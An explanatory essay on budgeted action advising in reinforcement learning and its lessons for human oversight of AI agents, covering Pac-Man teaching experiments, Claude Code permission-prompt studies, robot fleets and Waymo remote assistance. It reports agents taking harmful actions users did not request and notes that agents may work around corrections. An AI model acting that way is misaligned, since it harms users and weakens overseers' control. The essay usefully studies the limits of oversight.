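# Lessons from budgeted action advising for rationing human guidance to AI agents

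## How an advice budget works in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. In a branch of it called action advising, a teacher who already knows the task can tell the learning program, called the student, which action to take, but only a limited number of times. Researchers call this limit the advice budget, and most of their work is about how the teacher should use it so that the student learns as fast as possible.

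People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It makes more decisions than a person has time to check, so its supervisor has to choose when to guide it. Researchers in action advising have studied that choice for years, though mostly in video games and with programs as teachers. How much of their work applies to a person guiding an AI agent depends on how the original experiments worked.

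### Learning to play Pac-Man

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) put the problem into the form that later work adopted. The harder of its two tests was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player steers through a maze, eats pellets and avoids four ghosts. An ordinary pellet earns 10 points. A power pellet earns 50 and makes the ghosts edible for a short time, at 200 points each. The ghosts chase the player 80% of the time and otherwise move at random. A game ends when a ghost catches Pac-Man or after 2,000 steps.

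The *state* at any moment consists of the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the remaining pellets, the direction each ghost last moved, and whether each ghost is edible. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right, where the walls allow it. The *reward* is the points a move earns. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and learning the game means finding a policy that earns a high total score. An *episode* is one complete game, and a student plays hundreds.

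The student finds a good policy by learning *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the student's estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. If its Q-values are accurate, the student can play well by always taking the action with the highest one. They start as poor guesses, so after every move the student shifts the Q-value for that move slightly toward the points it just earned plus its estimate of the future reward from the new state. It also makes a random move one time in twenty here, because if it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it could miss a better action whose Q-value was too low.

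Pac-Man has too many states for a table with one entry per state, so the agents compute each Q-value from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet after a given move. They learn how much weight to give each feature. Torrey and Taylor built two kinds of player. The one with 16 simple features levels off at about 2,600 points a game, and the one with 7 carefully engineered features reaches about 3,800. Random play earns 250 points and a perfect game would earn 5,600. Having both kinds of player also let Torrey and Taylor test what happens when the weaker kind teaches the stronger.

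### The advising loop

The teacher is an agent that has finished learning, so its policy, π, no longer changes. The student begins with no knowledge of the game. Each step of its training runs as follows.

1. The student arrives in a state s, and the teacher observes that state.
2. If any budget remains, the teacher applies a rule to decide whether the state deserves advice.
3. If it does, the teacher names the action it would take itself, π(s), the budget falls by one, and the student makes that move. Otherwise the student chooses its own.
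4. The game returns points and a new state, and the student updates its Q-values just as it would after a move of its own choosing.

Once the budget reaches zero, the student carries on alone.

In step 4, the student treats an advised move like any other. It makes the move and learns what it was worth from the points that follow, without adopting the teacher's policy. Torrey and Taylor describe advice, from the student's side, as "a particularly lucky form of exploration". How much the advice helps depends partly on the student's starting estimates. A student that starts with high estimates for every action keeps trying new moves and is slow to repeat the ones the teacher showed it. Torrey and Taylor gave their students low starting estimates for this reason, so the gains they report were measured in students that readily repeat what has worked.

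Torrey and Taylor budget the advice of a teaching program, which never tires, mainly for the student's sake. They hoped that such programs would one day train human players of computer games, who have limited patience and attention. They add that some settings restrict communication, and that heavy advice from a teacher very unlike the student could hinder learning. The scarce attention in this founding paper is therefore the learner's, whereas in the oversight of AI agents it is the teacher's. Amir, Kamar and colleagues explicitly shifted the focus to the teacher's attention in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), and pointed out that watching the student takes up a human teacher's attention, as advising it does.

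Earlier work had provided some evidence that a little well-placed advice could replace a lot. *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks* (Torrey and Taylor, 2012) used partly trained teachers and no fixed advice budget. The teacher's probability of giving advice in a state depended on how much experience it had of that state compared with the student, and it gave no advice in states it had no experience of. In a maze task, this method performed about as well as advising with the same probability in every state, while using roughly a hundredth of the advice.

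### Four rules for spending the budget

The simplest rule from 2013 is *early advising*, in which the teacher advises in every state until the budget is gone. This is a reasonable baseline because a beginner knows least at the start.

*Importance advising* saves the budget for states in which the choice of action matters. Games have calm stretches where any move will do and tense moments where one wrong move loses everything. Torrey and Taylor measure the difference with the teacher's Q-values:

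I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The importance of state s, I(s), is the difference between the highest and lowest values the teacher assigns to the actions available there. In an invented example, the teacher might value a step left in an empty corridor at 1,510 points and a step right at 1,500, which makes the importance 10. With a ghost just to the right, left might be worth 1,500 and right only 1,100, which makes it 400. The teacher advises only where the importance reaches a threshold t. With a threshold of 200, the teacher would advise near the ghost but not in the empty corridor. A threshold of zero makes the rule the same as early advising.

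Clouse (1996) first introduced the formula as a measure of the learner's confidence in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Clouse applied it to the student's own Q-values. If they are all close together, the student has no clear favourite action and asks for help. Torrey and Taylor applied the same formula to the Q-values of a fully trained teacher. The teacher gives help when the gap is large, because the choice of action matters more in those states.

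Importance advising can still waste advice on a student that was about to make the right move anyway. *Mistake correcting* avoids this by having the student announce its intended action first. The teacher gives advice only if the state is important enough and the announced action differs from π(s). In the games, this required extra communication at every step, and Torrey and Taylor regarded the rule mainly as an upper bound on what good timing could achieve.

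*Predictive advising* tries to come close to that bound without the announcements. The teacher uses the student's behavior in the previous game to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict the student's next move. The teacher then advises whenever the state is important and the predicted move differs from its own choice. Prediction is hard because the student changes as it learns, makes random moves, and may perceive the game through features that the teacher lacks. When the prediction is wrong, the teacher may waste advice on a student that was already right or stay silent before a mistake.

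### What the experiments found

In the Pac-Man test, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and the students trained for 1,000 games. The other test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak motor must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The driver loses one point per step, and a good driver needs about 150 steps. The budget for this test was 100 pieces of advice.

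Training paused every few episodes for at least 30 evaluation games, in which the student played without advice, learning or random moves. The average scores from these games form a learning curve, and each published curve averages at least 30 independent students. Torrey and Taylor didn't expect advice to raise the level that students finally reach, so they compared the areas under the curves to measure how fast students learned. A large area means that the student became good early. Because the teacher is absent from the evaluation games, the area reflects only what the student itself has learned, and it excludes whatever the student lost during training.

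In Pac-Man the usual order, from best to worst, was mistake correcting, predictive advising, importance advising, early advising and no advice. Between the neighbours in this order the differences varied a good deal:

- Predictive advising did as well as mistake correcting, statistically, when teacher and student both used the 16 simple features. With the 7-feature pair it fell behind.
- Importance advising was only slightly better than early advising, and in one pairing, where teacher and student used different learning algorithms, the two were indistinguishable.
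- Early advising gave 7-feature students taught by 7-feature teachers no significant benefit over learning alone.
- Predictive advising dropped slightly below importance advising when a 7-feature teacher had to guess the moves of a 16-feature student. Its guesses were right 61% of the time there, against 79% to 86% in the other pairings.

The advising methods performed more similarly in Mountain Car. Its states differ less in importance, and the teachers guessed the student's next move correctly only about half the time, compared with a third by chance. Mistake correcting and importance advising kept small advantages. Predictive advising lost its lead over importance advising, and in one pairing neither predictive nor early advising was distinguishable from no advice.

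For each pairing, Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds and reported the one that worked best. Early advising has no threshold to tune, so this gave the other strategies an advantage, which casts the most doubt on importance advising's narrow lead. The result for mistake correcting looks more reliable, because Amir and colleagues again found it clearly ahead in their own Pac-Man experiments with the 7-feature player. After 200 training games, students advised this way averaged about 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best strategy.

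Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) did the same in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*. They added a small combat task from the strategy game StarCraft, with a budget of only 50 pieces of advice. Mistake correcting beat every other rule, while importance advising and early advising did equally well. The gap between the best and worst Q-values ignores the actions in between, so they also tried measuring importance by the variance of the Q-values and by their average distance from the mean. Neither made a significant difference in Pac-Man. Setting the threshold too high did make a difference, because few states then qualified for advice and the student did little better than one without a teacher.

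How quickly the teacher should give advice depended on the student. The simpler 16-feature students gained most when the teacher used nearly the whole budget in their first ten games. When the teacher and student both used 7 features, giving advice more slowly worked better, and with mistake correcting the best teachers spread their 1,000 pieces of advice over about 100 games.

Most surprisingly, even weak teachers can help. A 16-feature teacher, whose own play peaks near 2,600 points, advised 7-feature students capable of 3,800. Under mistake correcting and predictive advising, these students learned faster than they would have alone and then overtook their teacher. Importance advising and early advising did not help them. The best teachers in this pairing used up their advice quickly, before the student had passed them. No teacher in these mismatched pairs did any harm, probably because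 the student keeps collecting points and correcting its estimates (step 4 of the loop) long after the advice stops, so a mediocre suggestion slows it only a little and has no lasting effect.

The StarCraft task shows how much that explanation depends on the reward. In this task, a soldier must shoot an enemy from behind a barrier and loses 0.3 points at every step. A soldier that wanders for the full 1,000 steps loses 300 points, one that walks straight into the enemy and dies loses about 15, and one that wins cleanly gains about 20. Taylor and colleagues gave students a poor teacher, trained for 200 episodes instead of the good teacher's 500. These students also ended up scoring higher than their teacher, but they did so by learning to die quickly, which then made it much harder for them to learn to win.

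### What the setting takes for granted

The games satisfy several conditions so easily that a reader can miss them.

**The teacher has a fixed and effective policy.** Amir and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy is fixed. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) describes a case where this condition fails. When several agents learn at the same time, all their policies keep changing, and none can be designated the teacher in advance. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes a problem that remains even when the teacher's policy is fixed and good. The teacher's Q-values are correct only if the student keeps playing like the teacher after the advised move, which a beginner won't do. State importance is calculated from these Q-values, so it can be wrong too. A position can look harmless because an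 expert always escapes from it, yet be deadly for the student.

**The teacher and student share a set of actions.** Torrey and Taylor chose action advice because it doesn't require the two to learn in the same way or perceive the same features. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) adds that they should have the same goal, because the advice comes directly from the teacher's policy.

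**The student follows advice.** In the loop it simply makes the advised move. It has no way to refuse, and no reason to.

Taylor and colleagues note that their work assumes rewards are "directly available to the student" and doesn't address human teachers.

**Episodes restart.** When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends. The next game starts in the same maze with every pellet back in place, so no error is permanent, whereas some errors outside a game are.

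### From Pac-Man to AI agents

Researchers already describe AI agents in terms of states, actions and rewards. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats language models as policies that make a sequence of decisions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent receives the current web page and the shopping instruction, writes a text action such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button, and gets back the next page and a reward. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the actions include tool calls and code, and the agent is rewarded only at the end, if it has completed the task.

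Two 2026 papers also use an advice budget, with another model as the teacher. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, students can ask a language model for advice at most 60 times per episode, and each time the model names one permitted action. In *When and What to Teach*, the teacher demonstrates a whole task instead of naming a single action. A web agent first attempts each task alone. If it fails, the system decides whether to use a query on the teacher, which then carries out the task. If the teacher succeeds, its run and the student's failed run together become training data. When the teacher is a person, the elements of the original set-up correspond as follows.

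| Element | In the Pac-Man experiments | With a person overseeing an AI agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | A beginner that learns from every move | An agent that is capable from the start and may learn nothing during the task | Doubtful |
| Teacher | A trained program with a fixed policy | A busy human whose judgement varies and who may know the task less well than the agent | Doubtful |
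| State | The full game position | The instruction and everything the agent has read and done since | Partial: the person has to read it |
| Action | One of four moves | A tool call, a command or a message, in free text | Doubtful |
| Advice | The name of a move, which the student then makes | An approval, a refusal, a correction or a hint | Partial: the agent may misread it or work around it |
| Reward | Points after each move | Success or failure at the end, if anyone checks | Doubtful |
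| Q-values | Numbers that the teacher can look up | A person's sense of what is at stake | Doubtful |
| Budget | 1,000 pieces of advice | The number of decisions a person can attend to | Close, apart from the cost of watching |
| Episode | A game that starts afresh | A task whose effects may last | Doubtful |

The largest difference in scale is in the number of possible actions, which the row for actions doesn't show. A Pac-Man teacher chooses among at most four moves. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which models agents that pay for each tool they use, treats the set of possible actions as unbounded, because the agent can write any text into a tool call. It also treats the agent's entire interaction history as the state, which grows with every step. A teacher who names the right action therefore has to read that history and then write the action out. *Improving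 Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) suggests that naming an action may help a student most when there are very many to choose from, but that a person who can't make fast, low-level choices may do better to rate what the student has done, especially where the environment gives little reward.

The mapping also changes which of the four rules an overseer could use. Early advising only requires counting the advice given so far. Importance advising requires Q-values or a substitute for them, and a human has no table of Q-values to consult. Torrey and Taylor kept mistake correcting as an upper bound because students would have had to announce every move. It is easier to arrange with an AI agent, which writes out each tool call as text before it runs, so the software around the agent can hold the call until someone has reviewed it. The overseer still has to judge what the right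 action would have been.

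## What is rationed: advice, attention and the quality of attention

In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the teacher had a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, each naming a move. The teacher also looked at the game before every move to decide whether to advise, but those looks didn't count against the budget. Looking takes a program almost no time, but a person overseeing an AI agent often spends longer looking than advising. Typing "use the test database instead" takes a few seconds, while working out that the agent is about to change the wrong database may take several minutes of reading. A person's attention also varies in quality, and someone who has approved ninety harmless commands may barely read the next one.

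### Advice given

Torrey and Taylor limited advice mainly to spare the patience of human students. That reason doesn't apply to an AI agent, which doesn't tire of corrections. But there is still reason to limit advice when giving it is hard work. Amir and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car, where deciding whether to intervene takes less effort than taking over the controls. Similarly, an overseer may have to write a long correction or do part of the task to show the agent how.

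A small advice budget doesn't keep the cost of looking small, however. Suppose the teacher looks at every state, finds a reason to advise in a fraction f of them, and stops watching once it has given B pieces of advice. The number of looks this takes is, on average:

states inspected = B / f

With early advising f is 1, so 1,000 pieces of advice take 1,000 looks. Suppose the teacher instead waits for important states in which the student is about to make a mistake. If one state in 50 qualifies (an invented figure), f is 0.02 and the same 1,000 pieces of advice take 50,000 looks. A rule that saves advice for better moments lowers f, so the teacher must look at more states for each piece of advice. This is a drawback of mistake correcting, which gave the best results in 2013 and is easy to set up with an AI agent.

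### States inspected

Amir and colleagues kept the limit on advice and measured this burden by recording how many states the teacher had to assess and how long the teaching lasted. Which measure matters depends on the job. A person in a semi-autonomous car is there for the whole journey anyway, so the burden is how often they have to check what the car is doing. An expert who comes into a laboratory to train a robot gives up the whole session, so would prefer a short one.

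The game was again Pac-Man, with 7-feature players, and in the main comparisons the student had already played 100 games alone. Amir and colleagues first compared teachers that watch constantly with teachers that look only when the student asks. They tried three triggers for asking:

- The student's own Q-values in the state lie far apart, which suggests that the choice of move matters.
- Its Q-values lie close together, which was Clouse's sign of uncertainty.
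- The state is unlike those it has visited before.

Mistake correcting clearly performed best in this comparison, but the teacher had to watch constantly and assess 72,382 states. Students that asked for help needed less than a tenth of that attention. Even the most demanding of their rules, asking in unfamiliar states, required the teacher to assess only 6,359 states. These students learned faster than students without advice, but did much worse than those whose teacher watched constantly.

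Amir and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The student decides when the teacher should look, and the teacher decides whether the state is worth advice. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs help, so it switches back and forth less. The table compares the results, and in every row the teacher corrects only important mistakes.

| When the teacher looks | Learning | States assessed |
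|---|---|---|
| At every step | Very good | 72,382 |
| When the student thinks the state is important | Equally good (18.5 points higher on average) | 64,711 |
| When the student asks at random, half the time | Worse | More than 64,711 |
| When the student is uncertain | Worse than with random asking | More than with random asking |
| When the state is unfamiliar to the student | Worse than with random asking | More than with random asking |

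The student often flagged unimportant states as important, but it rarely missed an important one. The teacher had to look at each false alarm but gave no advice on it.

Asking when uncertain failed for the opposite reason. In a quiet corridor all moves are worth about the same, so the student's Q-values lie close together and it asks for help even though the choice hardly matters. The teacher sees that the state is unimportant and withholds its advice. The budget therefore lasts a long time, and the teacher has to keep checking states while it does. A language model can express uncertainty without Q-values, and how well its stated confidence matches its success rate is a separate matter. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be better guides to when to ask in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, such as mapping new territory.

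Asking in unfamiliar states also did relatively better when the student had learned the game without power pellets, which were then added. This student never learned to use them on its own, because it had already settled on low weights for the features that describe them, but it improved quickly with a teacher. Asking when uncertain eventually produced higher scores than asking in unfamiliar states, but it took much more of the teacher's time. Asking in states that seemed important was still the best of the joint rules.

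Letting the student choose when to ask for attention reduced the number of times the teacher had to look by about 11%. That would be a modest relief for a busy person, particularly as the teaching also lasted longer, though Amir and colleagues call the difference substantial. The student asked for attention in about half of all states until the budget ran out.

The joint rule reduced attention far more with a better student. When the student had played 300 games alone instead of 100, the rule required attention in 92,163 fewer states than constant watching. That reduction is larger than the 72,382 states that constant watching required in total with the weaker student, so constant watching must have required attention in more states with the better student. The relation B / f suggests that this is because a better student makes fewer mistakes, which lowers f, so the teacher has to watch for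 longer before it has used its advice.

A capable AI agent that rarely makes mistakes resembles the better-trained student. Its overseer must review more actions to find each mistake, and gains more from having the agent or a filter select what to show. Amir and colleagues point out that advice also helps a good student less, because the student has less left to learn. This is less reassuring when the overseer's job is to prevent damage, since a single rare mistake can still do serious damage.

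### The quality of each inspection

The Pac-Man teacher assesses its 72,000th state as well as its first. The best evidence on how people compare with it comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, Claude Code asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, until that default changed on several subscription plans in August 2026. The user reads the proposed action and approves or refuses it, which is close to mistake correcting with no importance threshold.

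Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study of how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

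Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly. The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the overall rate by only about two percentage points either way, so the doubts are about the study's design. The task was artificial, and testers with no code of their own to lose may have been more careless than a developer at work. But the study probably also made detection easier, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real one may look like ordinary problem-solving.

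The decline over a session is less certain than the low average. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people and don't show any individual becoming less careful. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the command at random, or how many testers met it late. If the people who got through 50 prompts were faster clickers to begin with, part of the decline would reflect that rather than fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. Presumably they expected permission prompts to be harmless.

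Figures from actual use are consistent with the study but are weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 97% of the commands are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Comparing prompts with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. They may just prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure alertness to the same thing, but the gap suggests that users read and push back when one decision covers a whole piece of work.

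Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover everything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A system that requests approval too often may therefore lead users to approve everything in advance.

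Serious harm gets past manual approval in real work. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. A model did the grading. Because the sessions had already been flagged, the share among all sessions is presumably far lower. The programmer Simon Willison was sceptical of other claims in the same announcement. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he asked for more independent confirmation that Anthropic's automated check stops hidden malicious instructions, but accepted that people who have to approve every few steps will not keep an agent safe.

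### Approving less and interrupting more

People change how they allocate their attention as they use an agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without requiring any approvals about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

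Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users try to pick the moments that matter, as the teachers in the Pac-Man experiments do. This is plausible, but some increase in interruptions would follow from the change of method alone, because users who approve everything in advance can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the old default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step.

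Users interrupt mostly for practical reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage. The data can't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't, so we can't use them to judge how well users monitor the agent.

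Constant monitoring takes little human time for most turns, since half of them last less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns take much more, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Human involvement also appears to be lower on harder work. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because some actions were wrongly classified as involving a human.

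The agent also asks for attention. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and in 11% of stops it requested approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that these may not be the right moments to stop, and Amir and colleagues' uncertain students illustrate how much the timing matters.

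### Two hundred prompts

A small calculation shows how the number of inspections and their quality interact. Suppose an agent produces 200 permission prompts in a session. Four of the commands are dangerous, one in each block of 50. The user detects dangerous commands at the rates from Anthropic's study, 17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. The expected number of dangerous commands the user catches is:

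0.17 + (3 × 0.05) = 0.32

In about 71% of such sessions the user would catch none of the four.

Now put a filter in front of the user which passes on 40 prompts and lets the other 160 commands run. The filter is imperfect. Three of the dangerous commands are among the 40, and the fourth runs without anyone seeing it. Since the user never gets beyond 40 prompts, the higher detection rate applies throughout:

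3 × 0.17 = 0.51

The user now reads a fifth as many prompts and catches about 60% more of the dangerous commands, but an average of 3.49 of the four still run, compared with 3.68 before. A perfect filter that showed the user all four would raise the average number caught only from 0.51 to 0.68. Better reading would help much more. A user who caught half of the dangerous commands among the same 40 prompts would stop 1.5 of the four.

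The filter improves safety only if users really do catch a smaller share of dangerous commands as the session goes on. If they caught 13.6% throughout, they would catch an average of 0.54 of the four dangerous commands without the filter and only 0.41 with it, because the filter hides one. Shorter queues would then save the user's time without improving safety. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that users read more carefully when dangerous prompts are more common, and the filter raises their share from 2% to 7.5%.

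The 2% is an assumption. For comparison, Anthropic judged 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is only a rough guide to how rare dangerous commands might be, because it includes harmless actions, such as most emails to customers, and leaves out some reversible actions that do a lot of harm.

### Many agents and few humans

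One person may also have to divide their attention among several agents. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with robots that all run the same policy. Each human supervisor can help only one robot at a time, either by steering it remotely or by resetting it after it gets stuck. The steering also provides training data for the shared policy. At every step, the system gives each robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

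Hoque and colleagues judged the rules for setting priorities by the *return on human effort*. With M supervisors and N robots, it is:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time spent helping)

The 1 only prevents division by zero when nobody helps. The formula counts time spent helping but not time spent looking, because the scoring system does the looking.

In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of competing rules. It gave priority to stuck robots, then to robots that were uncertain what to do, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. At the start, however, it did not free stuck robots, because they would soon have got stuck again. The supervisors steered other robots instead, which improved the policy for all the robots.

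Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors. With one supervisor for 100 walking robots, the robots fell over faster than the supervisor could reset them, which left hardly any time for teaching. The robots did about as well with 25 supervisors as with 50, and the return on human effort was highest with 10.

Choosing which robots to help also mattered less for learning than for keeping the fleet running. After training, Hoque and colleagues ran the robots for another 10,000 steps with resets but no steering. In the hardest task, in which a robot hand handles a cube, the policy trained under the best rule succeeded 6,033 times, compared with 7,360 for a policy trained with randomly assigned help and about the same amount of human time. In the two walking tasks, the policy trained under the best rule still did better than the one trained with random help.

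The supervisors in these simulations were trained programs. Hoque and colleagues state that their model assumes people who always know exactly what is happening and can switch between robots without delay, so it leaves out any loss in the quality of attention. They also ran a small physical test with four robot arms and two people. The same rule performed best in that test, but only by a small margin. One reason was that people often chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the robots learned to be uncertain in those situations and requested help they didn't need.

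Waymo's driverless taxis rely on a similar arrangement with human advisers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The assistants respond when a car requests information rather than monitoring it continuously, so the car, as the student in action advising, decides when the teacher looks. The car can use their advice or reject it.

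With one assistant for about 43 vehicles, this works as long as requests are rare and spread out. If each request took one minute (an invented figure), 70 assistants could handle at most 70 requests a minute, or one from each car every 43 minutes. How close Waymo normally comes to its limit isn't public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often their assistants intervene.

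On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing the company's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

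The surge also delayed urgent calls. Waymo blamed the surge for slow answers on its phone line for emergency services, according to a summary of a later hearing written by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

Requesting confirmation at a dark signal is a sensible rule for a single car, but it failed because one event led hundreds of cars to ask at once. A limit on the average number of requests would not have prevented this, since the monthly average could still have been low. The cars also got in each other's way, whereas Hoque and colleagues assume that each robot works independently. According to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking others, so assistants might have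 had to free them in a particular order. AI agents that run on the same model could produce a similar surge if a service they all use fails or returns a confusing message.

Waymo paused its service in the area during the power cut and told the cars to pull over and park. Afterwards it began giving the whole fleet more information about power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. This change reduces the demand for attention instead of adding assistants. It also relaxes a check that Waymo had introduced "out of an abundance of caution". Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often an assistant who received such a request told the car to do something different, and Waymo doesn't give that number in its account.

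## Which moments deserve guidance

An overseer who can't review everything has to let most of an agent's decisions pass. Saving guidance for selected moments makes sense if some moments matter much more than others, if someone can recognise them before the agent acts, and if guidance at those moments improves the outcome. All three conditions hold in Pac-Man, where a nearby ghost makes the next move matter more, the trained teacher's Q-values reflect the danger, and a student advised to go left does so. Each condition is open to doubt for an AI agent.

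### Importance and expected loss

Even with perfect Q-values, there is more than one way to rank moments. State importance, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value, measures how much the worst choice would cost but ignores how likely the student is to make it. *Expected loss* takes that likelihood into account:

L(s) = max Q(s, a) − Σ p(a) Q(s, a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the student takes action a without help, so the sum is the average value of the student's unaided action. L(s) is the average reward the student loses by not always taking the best action. Two invented states show how much the measures can differ.

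| | Q-values | Student's probabilities | Importance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100, 98, −400 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 500 | 5.98 |
| State B | 100, 60, 55 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 45 | 25.5 |

In state A, the student nearly always picks one of two good actions, but one time in a hundred it picks a disastrous one. The disastrous action is 500 points worse than the best one, so it adds 0.01 × 500 = 5 points to the expected loss. The second-best action is only 2 points worse and adds 0.49 × 2 = 0.98. In state B, no action is disastrous, but the student picks a mediocre one 60% of the time. A ranks far above B by importance, but the expected loss is more than four times as high in B.

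Expected loss is the right ranking for an overseer who wants the highest average reward and trusts the estimates. Importance is better for an overseer who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes, even if the average reward is somewhat lower. It also offers some protection against bad estimates, because it doesn't depend on how likely the student is to pick the disastrous action. Expected loss does, and it would also rank A first if that probability were 5% instead of 1%. Few people could tell 1% from 5% for an action they have never seen the agent take. Both measures depend on the disaster's value, though, and A would come first on both if that value were −2,400 instead of −400.

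The better choice also depends on whether advice or attention is scarce. Suppose the overseer sees what the student intends to do, and corrects only the disastrous action in A and either mediocre action in B. Each look then saves an average of 5 points in A and 25.5 in B, while each correction saves 500 points in A and an average of 42.5 in B. An overseer with a small advice budget and plenty of time to watch should keep the advice for A. A busy human usually has too little time to watch, which favours B unless the disaster is much worse than a 500-point loss.

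Torrey and Taylor's mistake correcting would waste most of its advice in state A, because it would also correct the harmless choice worth 98. On average, 49 of every 50 corrections would gain only two points. An overseer who can see the intended action does better to correct it only when it is worse than the best action by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 200 points, this rule would correct the disastrous action but not the harmless one.

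### Estimating the stakes without Q-values

Amir and colleagues warned that importance would probably not generalise well to settings where unrecoverable mistakes are rare, such as mapping new territory. They expected semi-autonomous driving to be more like Pac-Man, because a wrong move can cause an accident.

Much of an AI agent's work resembles the mapping task. It searches, reads files and drafts text that nobody has seen yet. A few actions are much more serious, but Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible suggests that they are rare. This favours selective guidance, but the importance formula is a poor way to find those actions. It measures the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions available. An agent with access to a command line can delete files or publish a password at almost any step, so the gap is huge even when the agent is only about to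 open a harmless document. A teacher who advised in every state the formula rates as important would advise nearly all the time, as in early advising. An overseer therefore has to rate the action the agent proposes as well as the state it is in.

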